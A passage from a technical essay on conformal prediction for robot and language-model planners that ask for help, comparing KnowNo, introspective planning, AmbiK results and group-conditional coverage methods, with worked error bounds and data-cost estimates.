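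The true rate can be anywhere between zero and the bound, depending on how many misses are singletons. In the earlier example of a robot that always gets hazards wrong, every miss is a singleton, so the robot's error rate equals the bound. At ε = 0.10, it does 39% of tasks alone and gets 26% of those wrong. At ε = 0.06, it does 31% alone and gets about 20% of those wrong. Lowering ε cuts the allowed failures by 40%, but the error rate among unprompted actions falls by only a quarter because the robot also acts alone less often.

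This makes the problem hard to fix with a stricter ε. To guarantee at most 5% errors among unprompted actions when a = 0.225, ε would have to be about 0.011. The robot would then ask for help more often, which would reduce a and require an even smaller ε.

### Introspective planning

Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024), in *Introspective Planning*, tried to make a kitchen robot's uncertainty match the ambiguity of its instructions. They built a knowledge base of 400 example tasks. For each task, a person marked the valid options, and the language model explained why they were valid. When a new instruction arrives, the program adds the three most similar examples to the prompt. The model then reasons about the new options before it judges them.

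The robot can use this reasoning in two ways. The conformal version calibrates the option probabilities as KnowNo does. The direct version has the model output the acceptable options itself, with no calibration and no guarantee.

The team extended KnowNo's kitchen dataset with safety-related objects such as ovens, deep fryers and trays of different materials. They used 400 tasks for calibration and 200 for testing, with a target of 85%. They also added metrics, because a robot that asks "Coke, Sprite or apple?" when someone wants a soda counts as a success under KnowNo's measures. "Overask" is the share of clear instructions on which the robot asks anyway. "Overstep" is the share of the robot's certain decisions that are wrong. These are the results with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo:

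| | KnowNo | Introspective, conformal | Introspective, direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 84.5% | 87.5% | 96.5% |
| Asked for help | 77.5% | 63.0% | 67.5% |
| Overask | 51.3% | 6.4% | 0.0% |
| Overstep | 35.3% | 21.6% | 3.8% |
| Set matches the valid options exactly | 37.5% | 58.0% | 93.0% |
| Set has an option that breaks the instruction | 51.0% | 27.5% | 5.5% |
| Set has an unsafe option | 7.0% | 3.0% | 0.5% |
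| Certain of an unsafe action | 1.0% | 1.5% | 0.5% |

KnowNo was within sampling error of its target, but its overstep rate was 35.3%. That is about half of the 67% the guarantee would allow, and far more than the 15% a user might expect from a robot with an 85% success rate.

But the overstep rate can also include correct decisions. The paper's formula counts decisions that are "certain but wrong", while its description also includes over-confident ones, and some of the results fit only the broader definition. In one test with GPT-3.5, a prompting method called Auto-CoT was certain on 118 of 200 tasks and overstepped on 66.1% of those, or about 78. It missed the user's intent on 57 tasks, so in at least 21 of the oversteps the robot must have chosen what the user wanted, perhaps by guessing at an ambiguous instruction. If KnowNo's figure also includes lucky guesses, its true unassisted error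 rate is below 35.3%.

Of the two conformal methods, KnowNo was certain on 45 tasks and introspective planning on 74. Multiplying these counts by the overstep rates gives about 16 oversteps for each. Introspective planning made the robot's unprompted actions more reliable on average by letting it do more easy tasks alone, but the number of oversteps hardly changed. The user still benefits from having fewer needless questions to answer.

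The direct version did best on nearly every measure, although it has no guarantee. Part of the gap comes from the target success rate, since a threshold calibrated for roughly 85% success will leave out right answers that a more cautious threshold would keep. Liang and colleagues acknowledge the gap and describe it as a trade-off between performance and a guarantee.

With the older GPT-3.5, KnowNo came closer to the worst case. On its original kinds of kitchen task, it acted without asking on 51 of 200 tasks and overstepped on 30 of those, or 58.8%, which is about equal to the 59% bound for that help rate.

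### Requests where safety matters

KnowNo chose an unsafe action without asking for help on two of the 200 tasks (1%), or about 4% of the 45 tasks it did alone. Two cases are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 3.6% of all tasks. The introspective conformal version had three such cases, so these results don't establish which of the two is safer.

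Liang and colleagues also built a set of 200 safety-critical scenarios. Some instructions become clear once the agent considers safety, such as a request to microwave "the bowl" when one bowl is metal and the other plastic. Others remain ambiguous because several choices are safe. The rest are clear but dangerous, such as "place a metal bowl in the microwave".

KnowNo's success rate on this set was 83%, so coverage did not fall sharply. The four prompting baselines without conformal calibration succeeded on only 45% to 55% of the tasks. KnowNo did better largely because it asked for help on 78% of the tasks, which kept the safe option available. The team had also added safety scenarios to the calibration data, so these hazards were less unexpected than the rare ones in the earlier worked example.

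KnowNo included an unsafe option in 64% of its prediction sets. A robot that asks whether to use the metal bowl or the plastic one avoids an unassisted error, but its owner has to know that metal is dangerous. Direct introspective planning succeeded on 93% of these tasks and included an unsafe option in 6% of its sets. The paper reports no results for the conformal version on these tasks, so the 93% comes without a guarantee. It also reports no overstep or unsafe-action rate for them. KnowNo missed on 17% of tasks and acted alone on 22%, so anywhere from none to 77% of its unprompted actions could have been wrong.

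On 100 ordinary kitchen tasks with new objects and instructions, KnowNo succeeded on 80% with GPT-3.5 and 85% with GPT-4 Turbo, while direct introspective planning succeeded on 88% and 92%. With GPT-3.5, KnowNo asked for help on 86 tasks and acted without asking on 14. It failed on 20 tasks overall, more than the 14 it did alone, so you can infer almost nothing from the success rate alone about how often it was wrong on those 14.

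### AmbiK and the robot that never asks

A robot that never asks has a = 1, so the bound on its unassisted errors is ε. One benchmark suggests that even this case, which should be easy, can go badly wrong.

*AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 pairs of kitchen tasks, each with a clear instruction and a slightly reworded, ambiguous one. Of the ambiguous versions, 42% depend on the user's preferences, 42.5% on common sense and 15.5% on safety. The robot should always ask about preferences, such as which mug to use. In a safety task, such as picking a plate for heating buffalo wings, it should usually recognise a microwave-safe one without help.

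The team set the target at 80%, calibrated several conformal methods on 100 tasks and tested them on 800. Besides KnowNo, they tried LofreeCP, which scores answers by how often they appear in repeated samples and how similar they are. They also tried a prompt telling the model to label its answer "certain" or "uncertain". The table gives the share of keywords from the user's intended action that appeared in the prediction set, followed by how often the robot asked on safety tasks.

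| Method and model | Clear | Preference | Common sense | Safety | Asked (safety) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo, GPT-3.5 | 28% | 6% | 16% | 12% | 0% |
| KnowNo, GPT-4 | 9% | 2% | 7% | 6% | 0% |
| KnowNo, Llama-3-8B | 36% | 17% | 16% | 18% | 52% |
| LofreeCP, GPT-4 | 14% | 12% | 11% | 9% | 19% |
| LofreeCP, Llama-2-7B | 53% | 47% | 46% | 53% | 100% |
| Certain/uncertain prompt, GPT-4 | 69% | 33% | 46% | 37% | 0% |

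KnowNo never asked for help on any type of task with either GPT model. Both thresholds q̂ round to 1.00, so an option needed almost no probability to stay in the set. Ivanova and colleagues conclude that the set still rarely held a second option because the models gave their first choice so much more probability than the rest. With Llama-3-8B, KnowNo asked on about half of the tasks of every type, clear or ambiguous, much as it might with a random score.

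On safety tasks, the benchmark counts not asking as the correct decision. KnowNo with GPT-4 therefore gets a perfect help-seeking score on these tasks, even though its sets contain only 6% of the intended keywords. The help-seeking score is of little value without a check on what the robot chose.

These percentages are not coverage rates, because a good plan can use words other than the keywords. For KnowNo with GPT-3.5, the paper also gives 23% on safety tasks in a separate comparison, about twice the figure in the table. A baseline that named one action scored zero everywhere with every model, which suggests a problem in the scoring or the set-up. Still, on clear tasks with GPT-4, the certain/uncertain prompt matched 69% of the keywords, against 9% for KnowNo. A gap that large is hard to reconcile with 80% coverage. Either the calibration examples did not match the test tasks, or the test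 counted different answers as correct than calibration did.

The same team also ran KnowNo with GPT-3.5 on KnowNo's original kitchen tasks, where it asked for help at least 80% of the time and succeeded on 79% of tasks. AmbiK's tasks are longer and list about 23 objects, compared with three or four in KnowNo's. The same method can therefore go from asking most of the time to never asking when the tasks change, even if the designer recalibrates.

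### Tests on newer models

GPT-4 Turbo and the models in AmbiK are at least two years old, so their error rates are a poor guide to current robots. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested more recent models that plan from images, using 6,069 instructions that a robot should decline or ask about. The best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, declined or asked about 39.0% of them. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview, which Google built for robots, did so for 16.5%. Better prompting raised the robotics model to 93.6% and OpenAI's GPT 5.4 Mini to 88.6%. None of these systems used conformal prediction, and a planner that declined everything would score 100%. Still, recent planners tended to act when they shouldn't in these tests, and much of this depended on the prompt.

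The best evidence on a conformal rule with newer models comes from exam questions. In Wang and colleagues' system, three language models debate, and the system passes uncertain questions to a person. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B, all from 2025. Before any debate, with ε = 0.05, the system answered 14.6% of a set of logic questions without asking a person and got 9% of those wrong, compared with a bound of 34%. In health, it answered 20% alone and got 8% of those wrong. In the other eight subjects and question sets, the error rate among its own answers was below 5%.

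The worst case is not typical, because when a model's confidence is informative, most misses fall on questions where the set holds several options, and the agent refers those questions to a person. But even with 95.2% coverage on the logic questions, slightly above target, the answers given without help were wrong nearly twice as often as one might expect from ε.

The error rate rose when the system kept debating until a singleton appeared. Among logic questions, 11% of answers were wrong when the first singleton appeared in the second round, and 19% were wrong when it appeared in the third or fourth. The coverage guarantee holds for a round chosen in advance, not for the first round that produces a single answer. The same limit applies to an agent that keeps reconsidering until its confidence is high enough to act.

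### Calibrating on the tasks the agent would do alone

An audit on new labelled tasks can estimate this error rate too, if the designer counts only the tasks that the agent does alone. If the agent makes no mistakes on 59 of them, the designer can be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%. A robot that does 22.5% of its tasks alone would need about 260 tasks to produce those 59. Showing a rate below 1% with the same confidence would take 299 tasks done alone without a mistake, which would require about 1,330 tasks in total.

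Jin and Ren (2024), in *Confidence on the Focal*, offer a guarantee for selected cases, called selection-conditional coverage:

P(the prediction set contains the right answer, given that the case was selected) ≥ 1 − ε.

They cite KnowNo among the systems that treat a small set as a sign of confidence. Selecting cases this way breaks exchangeability, because the tasks that look certain are not a random draw from the tasks used in calibration. Their most striking example comes from an earlier analysis of drug-discovery data by Jin and Candès. The nominal miss rate was 1%, but among compounds whose set contained only "active", more than 30% of the sets were wrong. By the ε/a bound, those compounds made up at most about 3% of the total.

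The JOMI method restores a fair comparison by choosing which calibration tasks to use. Suppose a robot has 400 calibration tasks and receives a request for which the ordinary set contains only one answer, so it would act without asking. The program swaps the request with each calibration task in turn. If the robot would also have acted without asking on the task now in the request's place, that task joins a reference set. The program repeats this for each candidate answer, because placing the request among the calibration tasks can slightly shift the first threshold. It then sets a second threshold using only the reference tasks.

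If the robot acts alone on 22.5% of tasks, the reference set holds about 90 tasks. For 85% coverage, the second threshold is the 78th smallest score among them. Suppose the robot was right on only 63 of the 90. The 78th score then belongs to a task it got wrong, so the second threshold is looser than the first. Many of the new sets will have two or more options, and the robot would have to ask about requests it would have acted on alone under the first threshold.

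The guarantee for this second set holds across all requests whose first set was a singleton. If the robot acts only when the second set is also a singleton, it selects again from those requests. If half of those requests pass this second test, the error rate among the resulting actions could be as high as 0.15/0.5, or 30%, which is lower than 67% but still twice ε.

JOMI assumes that the calibration tasks and the new task are exchangeable and that the selection rule ignores the order of the calibration tasks, but it assumes nothing about the model. Jin and Ren tested it on predicted stays in intensive care, treating an interval of five days or less as confident. Ordinary conformal intervals missed too often for the selected patients, and JOMI widened them until coverage matched the target. In the drug data, ordinary sets covered some selected groups too rarely and others too often, and changing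 the score reversed the direction of the error for these groups, so a designer can't assume that ordinary sets will err toward covering too often, which is the safer error.

### A reliability estimate for each decision

In *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) instead let the user set a budget β for the share of all questions on which the system may act and be wrong. The system acts only if it can show that its current answer is reliable enough.

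To do so, it describes each question by the probability of the leading answer and that answer's margin over the runner-up. It finds the 128, 256 or 512 calibration questions most similar on these two measures and calculates how often the system was right on them. It then subtracts one correction for differences between those questions and the new one, and another for sampling error. If the result is at least 1 − α, it acts. Otherwise it continues the debate or, after the last round, passes the question to a person.

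The budget has three parts, β = δ + α + γ. Here δ is the chance that the calibration misleads, α is the error rate accepted for each action, and γ covers whatever the two numbers leave out. (The paper writes the last term as ε_act.) The error rate among the system's own answers is then at most

α + γ + δ/a.

Only δ is divided by the share of questions the system answers without asking, so the limit weakens much more slowly as the system asks more. The table applies the formula to four sets of exam questions, with the paper's δ = 0.03 and γ = 0.02.

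| Questions | Answered alone | β/a | α + γ + δ/a | Measured error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA (logic) | 28% | no limit | 39% | 11% |
| MMLU-Pro (professional subjects) | 71% | 53% | 39% | 6% |
| ARC (school science) | 76% | 29% | 23% | 3% |
| BBH (mixed reasoning) | 84% | 39% | 34% | 4% |

The improvement is largest for LogiQA, where dividing the whole budget by a would give no limit. But even the new limits are several times the measured rates, and a limit of 34% errors is too high for most people to trust a robot near a stove. The limits are this loose partly because of the sampling correction, which is about 0.077 with 512 neighbours. Even a system that was right on all 512 could not show more than 92% reliability. On two smaller question sets, the procedure chose budgets above 0.75, which Wang and colleagues treat as a sign of too little data rather than a usable setting.

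When the team tuned a plain confidence threshold to answer the same share of questions, its accuracy was within 0.4 percentage points of the method's. The method adds a way to turn a stated budget into a rule before deployment.

The method needs two assumptions that ordinary conformal prediction doesn't. The first correction must be large enough to cover how much reliability varies among neighbouring questions. And an answer that seems reliable based on the two numbers must not be much less reliable when judged on the full record of the debate. The team checked both assumptions with diagnostics, which can reveal a bad choice but can't prove that a choice is good. If either assumption fails, the error bound increases by the probability of that failure.

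A confident mistake about a metal bowl would break the second assumption. Suppose a robot is 97% sure it should put the bowl in the microwave, and the request's nearest neighbours are hundreds of harmless requests on which the robot was equally sure and nearly always right. Their record would justify acting, because the two numbers don't reflect what the bowl is made of.

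## Can coverage be guaranteed for each kind of task?

A guarantee for every individual request would solve the problem of the metal bowl, because hundreds of harmless requests could no longer offset a mistake with the bowl in an average. Vovk in 2012, and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in 2014, proved that no useful method can give such a guarantee without assumptions about how situations and right answers are related. A designer can get a guarantee for each kind of task named in advance. The main drawback is that this requires more labelled examples.

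### Why no method can cover every situation

Suppose a method promised at least 85% coverage in every situation, however situations and right answers happened to be related.

1. Pick any kitchen scene and any of the robot's five options, such as putting the metal bowl in the microwave.
2. Imagine a second world that matches the real one everywhere except in that exact scene, where the metal bowl is always right.
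3. The calibration tasks almost never include that exact scene, so they look the same in both worlds, and the method builds the same prediction sets from them.
4. In the second world, the set for that scene must contain the metal bowl at least 85% of the time. The sets are the same, so it must also do so in the real world.
5. The argument works for any option, so each of the five must be in the set at least 85% of the time.

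When inputs are continuous, any exact scene has probability zero. The formal proof therefore changes the right answer on a small region around the scene, then shrinks that region. *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification with Missing Covariates* (2024) gives this proof for both numerical answers and a list of classes. For a numerical answer, Barber and colleagues restate the result as prediction intervals of infinite average length at almost every point. The textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues gives the version for a list of options, which step 5 uses.

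In every scene, the kitchen robot's prediction sets would be at least as large on average as those built from a useless score. The robot would therefore ask for help most of the time, even when someone wants the only apple on the counter.

A robot's prompts are text, so they aren't continuous, but the argument still works for any prompt that the calibration set is unlikely to contain. If a prompt comes up once in 100,000 tasks, a set of 400 calibration tasks has at most a 0.4% chance of including it. Each option must then be in that prompt's prediction set at least 84.6% of the time.

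*Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) derives the impossibility from classical results about statistical tests. Dropping an option from the set amounts to rejecting the hypothesis that it is right, and no test can reliably reject a hypothesis that can't be distinguished from the truth using the data. The paper also gives a familiar case where coverage does hold for every input. If the answer depends linearly on the inputs, with normally distributed noise of constant variance, the textbook regression interval has exactly the stated coverage. The theorem therefore rules out only guarantees made without assumptions, but nobody has a comparably simple and trustworthy model of when a language model picks the wrong bowl.

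### Every group above a minimum size

A designer might ask for a weaker guarantee of 1 − ε coverage in every group that makes up at least a fraction δ of all tasks. Smaller groups would have no protection. Running the ordinary method at a failure rate of ε·δ provides this guarantee, as in the earlier example, where 95% coverage for every tenth of the population required 99.5% coverage overall.

Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do much better. In that example, their bound implies that intervals must average at least 95% of the length of the shortest intervals that reach 99.5% coverage.

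This is because exact situations don't repeat, so a "group" can be any list of situations. One such list is the 10% of tasks whose right answers are most surprising. A method that covers 95% of these tasks and 100% of the rest has 99.5% coverage overall. A guarantee for "every group" includes this one, even though the designer never meant to protect it specifically.

The result changes if the designer restricts which groups the guarantee must cover, for example to groups of similar requests. Barber and colleagues measure the richness of a collection of groups by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of points that the groups can separate in every possible way. Useful sets are possible when this dimension is small compared with the number of calibration examples in a group. When the dimension reaches about twice the size of the whole dataset, a slightly stronger version of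 the guarantee is again no better than a stricter ε.

If each task is a list of d numbers and a group is every task within some distance of a point, the collection of groups has dimension d + 1. With 400 examples, the impossible range starts at d = 801. Language models often represent a piece of text with more numbers than that, so groups of the form "all requests similar to this one" can be too rich a collection for a calibration set of KnowNo's size, though a short list of named kinds is not.

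### A separate threshold for each named kind

The simplest method for named kinds of task is Mondrian conformal prediction, which Vovk and colleagues introduced in 2003. The name refers to Piet Mondrian's paintings, which divide the canvas into separate rectangles.

1. Write a rule that puts every task into exactly one kind, using only what the robot will know before it acts.
2. Choose an allowed failure rate for each kind. The rates can differ.
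3. Sort the calibration tasks by kind, and compute a threshold q̂ for each kind from its own examples.
4. On a new task, apply the rule to find the kind, then use that kind's threshold.

The calibration tasks and the new task are still exchangeable within one kind, so the same proof by ranks applies. It gives coverage of at least 1 − ε within each kind, which is called group-conditional coverage.

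Separate thresholds would help the earlier robot that always got hazards wrong. On routine tasks, which made up 95% of the total, the right option's score was spread evenly between 0 and 0.8. On hazardous tasks, it was always 0.9. With a very large calibration set and ε = 0.1, the separate thresholds q̂ are 0.72 for routine tasks and 0.9 for hazardous ones.

| Rule | Coverage, routine | Coverage, hazardous | Overall failures | Robot asks |
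|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold, ε = 0.10 | 94.7% | 0% | 10% | 61% |
| One threshold, ε = 0.04 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 88% |
| Two thresholds, ε = 0.10 for each | 90% | 100% | 9.5% | 57% |
| Two thresholds, ε = 0.05 routine, 0.01 hazardous | 95% | 100% | 4.8% | 67% |

With two thresholds at ε = 0.10, the robot asks about every hazard and still asks fewer questions overall than with a single threshold. The single threshold had to cover 94.7% of routine tasks to make up for the hazards it missed. Once hazards have their own threshold, routine tasks need only 90% coverage.

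The robot also asks no more often about routine tasks, however loose the threshold for hazardous tasks has to be.

Coverage for one kind of task is still an average over all tasks of that kind. Suppose a designer treats all microwave requests as one kind, the robot is guaranteed to fail on at most 1% of them, and a fifth of them involve metal. By the ε/w bound, the robot could fail on up to 5% of the metal ones. If fewer than one in a hundred microwave requests involved metal, the guarantee would allow the robot to fail on every metal one.

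### What the examples cost

Only examples of a given kind of task count towards the threshold for that kind. To have 99% confidence of 99% coverage, a designer needs 459 of them. If the kind makes up 1% of tasks, the designer must collect about 45,900 tasks at random to get that many. Ren and colleagues took an hour and a half to label 400 single-step examples. At that rate, labelling 45,900 would take about 172 hours. The table gives the same calculation for other limits, all at 99% confidence.

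| Failure rate allowed in the kind | Examples of the kind | Random tasks needed | Labelling time, random tasks | Labelling time, that kind only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 29 | 2,900 | 11 hours | 7 minutes |
| 5% | 90 | 9,000 | 34 hours | 20 minutes |
| 1% | 459 | 45,900 | 172 hours | 1.7 hours |
| 0.1% | 4,603 | 460,300 | 1,726 hours | 17 hours |

The last column shows why people should deliberately collect examples of the rare kind of task. Someone could label 459 staged scenes with metal and plastic bowls in an afternoon, plus the time to set them up. But staged scenes may be easier than real ones. If every staged metal bowl is shiny and in plain view, the threshold will be set for bowls like that, and the guarantee won't extend to a dull one behind the kettle.

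A designer could instead filter a log of real requests and label only those of the rare kind. This keeps the examples realistic and limits the labelling, but it needs a long log. A robot that handles 20 requests a day would take more than six years to log 45,900 requests, while a hundred such robots would take 23 days.

Deliberately gathering examples of a rare kind of task makes that kind far more common in the calibration set than in use. This affects a pooled threshold but not separate thresholds, because each of those uses a single kind. *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives a coverage guarantee when groups have different shares in calibration and in use. This guarantee holds on average over the robot's real mix of tasks, but the rare kind still has little influence on that average.

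### When to skip calibration and always ask

If a robot can recognise a dangerous kind of task, its designer could have it always ask for help with that kind, without any calibration. For a kind that makes up 1% of tasks, this adds at most one question per hundred tasks, or one every five days for a robot with 20 requests a day. By comparison, lowering ε from 0.10 to 0.04 with a single threshold added 27 questions per hundred tasks in the worked example.

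By default, Mondrian calibration makes the robot always ask for help when it has too few examples of a kind of task. With ε = 0.01, that means fewer than 99 examples.

Calibrating a kind of task separately is more worthwhile when the kind is common. If a fifth of requests involve the stove, always asking about them could add 20 questions per hundred requests, which would annoy most people. Common kinds also need less labelling. At a share of 20%, about 2,300 random tasks contain 459 examples, and labelling all the tasks would take under nine hours. For a rare hazard that the robot can recognise, I see little reason to spend 172 hours on labels when always asking would add only an occasional question.

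Asking every time doesn't protect against a helper who picks the wrong option. It also makes the quality of the recognition rule more important, because a rule that flags 5% of tasks to catch the 1% that are dangerous could add as many as five questions per hundred tasks.

### Tasks that belong to several kinds

A single request might involve heat, a child in the room, and a new user. Mondrian calibration requires each task to belong to exactly one kind, so the designer would have to treat every combination of features as a separate kind. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 combinations, and at 459 examples each, the designer would need about 470,000 examples.

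Barber and colleagues proposed a method that computes a threshold for each group and uses the loosest one among the groups a task belongs to. *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) says this method may be impossible to compute and is severely conservative, with coverage far above the target. A robot with such high coverage would ask many needless questions.

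Another approach, from Jung and colleagues (2023), fits the threshold as a sum. The threshold might start at 0.70, rise by 0.15 if the task involves heat and rise by 0.05 if a child is present, reaching 0.90 when both apply. Quantile regression sets these amounts so that a fraction 1 − ε of calibration scores fall below the threshold. The threshold slightly overfits the calibration tasks, so new tasks exceed it too often. In simulations by Gibbs and colleagues, coverage could fall far below 1 − ε even with fairly large samples.

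Gibbs and colleagues correct this by including the new task in the fit. For each candidate option, the program assumes that the option is right, adds its score to the calibration scores and refits the threshold. It keeps the option if its score is no higher than the refitted threshold for that task. All N + 1 tasks then have the same role in the fit, as they do in the proof by ranks. For a group G that makes up a share P(G) of tasks, and for scores without ties, the result is

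1 − ε ≤ coverage in G ≤ 1 − ε + (number of groups) / ((N + 1)·P(G)).

The left side is the guarantee, and it holds for every named group at once, even if the groups overlap. The right side limits how far coverage can exceed the target, but the limit is loose for rare groups unless there is a lot of data. With 20 groups and 400 examples, coverage for a group with a 1% share could be as high as 100%, so the robot might ask about every task in that group. Limiting the excess to five percentage points would take about 40,000 examples. A randomised version has exact coverage at any sample size, but the robot may then act on a request one day and ask about the same request the next.

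The method also works with gradual weights. For any weighting function f in a chosen collection, it ensures that

average of f(task) × (1 if covered, 0 if not, minus (1 − ε)) = 0,

exactly in the randomised version, and with the average at or above zero for non-negative weights otherwise. If f is always 1, this is ordinary marginal coverage. If f can be any function, it is coverage in every situation, which is impossible. In between, a designer could pick a function that grows as a person's hand gets closer to the knife, without having to decide where "close" begins. For very flexible collections, exact coverage is out of reach, but the method can estimate how far off the coverage will be.

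All of these groups are defined by the situation. Sometimes the designer wants coverage for a group defined by the right answer, such as tasks where the robot should leave the stove alone. The robot doesn't know the right answer in advance, but it can compare each candidate answer with the threshold for that candidate's type. Mondrian calibration allows this for non-overlapping types, and *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends it to overlapping groups defined by the situation and the answer together.

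### Finding misplaced confidence without naming a kind

The next method is meant to find tasks on which the model is confidently wrong, whatever their subject. In *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores*, Kaur, Jordan and Alaa (2025) sorted photographs by the classifier's confidence and by the rank it gave the right label. When the classifier's first choice was wrong, coverage fell as confidence rose. Ideally, the threshold would depend on both confidence and rank, but the rank is unknown until the right label is known.

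They therefore use a stand-in called the trust score, from earlier work by Jiang and colleagues. After discarding outliers from the training data, the program measures the distance from the new photograph to the nearest training example with a label other than the predicted one. It divides this by the distance to the nearest example with the predicted label. A low ratio means the photograph looks more like some other class, so high confidence is suspicious. The threshold then varies smoothly with confidence and trust, using the method of Gibbs and colleagues.

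The table compares it with an ordinary conformal method at a 90% target. The coverage gap is the average distance from 90%, in percentage points, across bins of confidence and trust. The long-tailed collections have many pictures of some classes and few of others.

| Photographs | Gap, ordinary | Gap, trust scores | Average set, ordinary | Average set, trust scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 6.4 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 22.4 |
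| ImageNet, long-tailed | 4.5 | 2.2 | 50.4 | 58.6 |
| Places365 | 5.8 | 4.4 | 14.2 | 16.0 |
| Places365, long-tailed | 5.6 | 1.7 | 43.5 | 37.1 |

The gap shrank on all four collections. Kaur and colleagues write that the sets were not significantly larger. That is fair for three of the collections, but on ImageNet the average set grew fivefold. On Places365, plain Mondrian calibration on the same bins did better than the smooth version, with a gap of 2.4 and smaller sets. When they binned ImageNet by the true rank instead of the trust score, the gap fell from 33 points to 24, so coverage still differed greatly between photographs the classifier got right and those it got badly wrong.

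They also tried the method on photographs of skin conditions, without giving it the patients' skin types. Coverage for the worst-covered skin type rose from 86% to 87%, while the average set grew from 27 conditions to 30. Calibrating on each skin type separately left the lowest coverage at 86%. These differences in coverage are about the size of the measurement error, but the growth in set size is well beyond it.

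A help-seeking agent would need a different trust score. ImageNet has the same 1,000 labels for every photograph, but a robot's options change with each request, so "the nearest example with a different label" has no direct meaning. Even with a suitable trust score, a request involving a metal bowl might resemble many past requests where using the microwave was fine, and so score highly. Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not help when the trust score is a poor guide to the rank of the right answer. They report set sizes but not how often a set held only one option, so the effect on how many questions an agent would ask is unknown.

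### Penalising uneven failure

Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, change what the guarantee averages. Let α(x) be the failure rate in situation x. Ordinary conformal prediction keeps the average of α(x) at or below ε. Their target is

(average of α(x)^k)^(1/k) ≤ ε.

With k = 1, this is the ordinary guarantee. With k = 2, a situation with a failure rate of 100% counts a hundred times as much as one with a rate of 10%, so failures concentrated in a few situations reach the limit much faster. The guarantee implies that the share of situations with a failure rate of t or more is at most (ε/t)^k. For ε = 0.1, at most half of situations can have a failure rate of 20% or more when k = 1, a quarter when k = 2, and an eighth when k = 3.

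For a kind of task with share w, the ε/w bound becomes

failure rate ≤ ε / w^(1/k).

If ε = 0.15 and k = 2, the guarantee allows total failure only for kinds that make up 2.25% of tasks or less, compared with 15% under the ordinary guarantee. A hazard that makes up 1% of tasks would still have no protection. Limiting its failure rate to 5% would require ε = 0.005, ten times looser than the 0.0005 that the ordinary one requires.

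Controlling α(x) itself in this way is hard, because each exact situation usually appears only once in the data. For k = 2, the ordinary method would work if run at a failure rate of ε², since α(x)² is never more than α(x), but at ε = 0.1 that requires 99% coverage overall. Lee and Ren instead control a version averaged over a neighbourhood of similar situations. The program draws neighbourhoods at random and assigns two calibration tasks to each, with more weight on tasks near the centre. The probability that two independent tasks from the same neighbourhood are both misses is the square of that neighbourhood's failure rate. The program therefore loosens the threshold until the weighted share of double misses, plus a small correction, is at most ε². If hazards are scattered among harmless requests that look similar, the neighbourhood average will hide them.

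In one simulation with a target miss rate of 20% and 2,000 calibration examples, a fifth of situations were much noisier than the rest. With a crude score, the ordinary method missed far more than 20% of the time in some situations, probably the noisy ones, and the new method widened its intervals to prevent this. With a score that adjusted for the noise, the two methods gave similar intervals.

The procedure still uses one threshold for all tasks, so it protects against hazards by making the robot more cautious on every task. In the worked example with ε = 0.1 and k = 2, it would have to raise q̂ to 0.9 if the neighbourhoods kept hazards apart from routine tasks. The robot would then ask for help on 88% of tasks, compared with 57% with two separate thresholds.

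It also needs much more data. Because of the correction term, the program needs roughly 1/ε² pairs of tasks before it can set any finite threshold. That is 200 tasks at ε = 0.1, but 80,000 at ε = 0.005, or 300 hours of labelling. The ordinary method needs only 1,999 tasks for its average guarantee at ε = 0.0005, though its robot would probably ask more questions. Lee and Ren recommend k = 2 for most practical problems because larger values need substantially more data.

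### Hazards that nobody named

Separate thresholds protect a kind of task only if the designer gave it its own group before calibration. All other tasks go into a remainder group with its own threshold, where the ε/w bound applies as before. If the designer made groups for metal in the microwave and hands near knives, but not for mixing cleaning products such as bleach and vinegar, requests to mix them would get the same threshold as requests to fetch apples. At ε = 0.15, the robot could fail on all the mixing requests if they made up 15% or less of the remainder group.

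The robot also has to recognise which kind of task it has been given. If its object detector misses one metal bowl in ten, a tenth of the requests with metal bowls get the ordinary threshold, and the robot could fail on all of those, even if it fails on only 1% of the requests where it recognises the bowl.

For this reason, a broad kind of task can be safer than a precise one. A rule that flags any request with the word "microwave" is less likely to misclassify a request than one that depends on identifying metal. However, the agent will ask more questions, and the designer has to set a stricter ε because the dangerous requests are only a fraction of the broad kind.

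### Testing for uneven coverage

After calibration, a designer can also use labelled test tasks to look for kinds of task with poor coverage. The usual approach is to sort the tasks into groups and compare each group's coverage with the target. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) found that this often fails when the groups come from automatic clustering, and proposed training a classifier instead.

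The classifier receives a description of each test task and predicts the probability that the prediction set contains the right answer. If coverage is 90% in every situation, no classifier can do better than predicting 90% every time. If one does better on tasks it wasn't trained on, coverage must be uneven. With a suitable scoring rule, its advantage over the constant 90% prediction estimates the average distance between coverage and the target. Apart from sampling noise, a weak classifier can only make this estimate too small.

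One test used simulated data with eight features, only one of which affected coverage. The first set of intervals had uneven coverage that differed from 90% by an average of 9.8 percentage points, and the second had 90% coverage everywhere. With 1,500 test points, the classifier method estimated the average difference as 9.1 points for the first set and about zero for the second. The clustering method estimated 1.6 and 1.4 points, and its estimates for the two sets still barely differed with 5,000 test points. A method that searches for the worst-covered slice of the data reported serious under-coverage for both sets, although the second had none.

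The classifier method is good at finding broad unevenness, but it can easily miss a failure limited to a rare kind of task. If a kind that makes up 1% of tasks has no coverage at all, it adds only 0.01 × 0.9, or 0.9 percentage points, to the average distance. The estimate varied by about that much between runs in the simulation with perfect coverage. The classifier would also have only about 15 examples of that kind to learn from among 1,500 test tasks. A result near zero is therefore weak evidence that no rare kind is failing.

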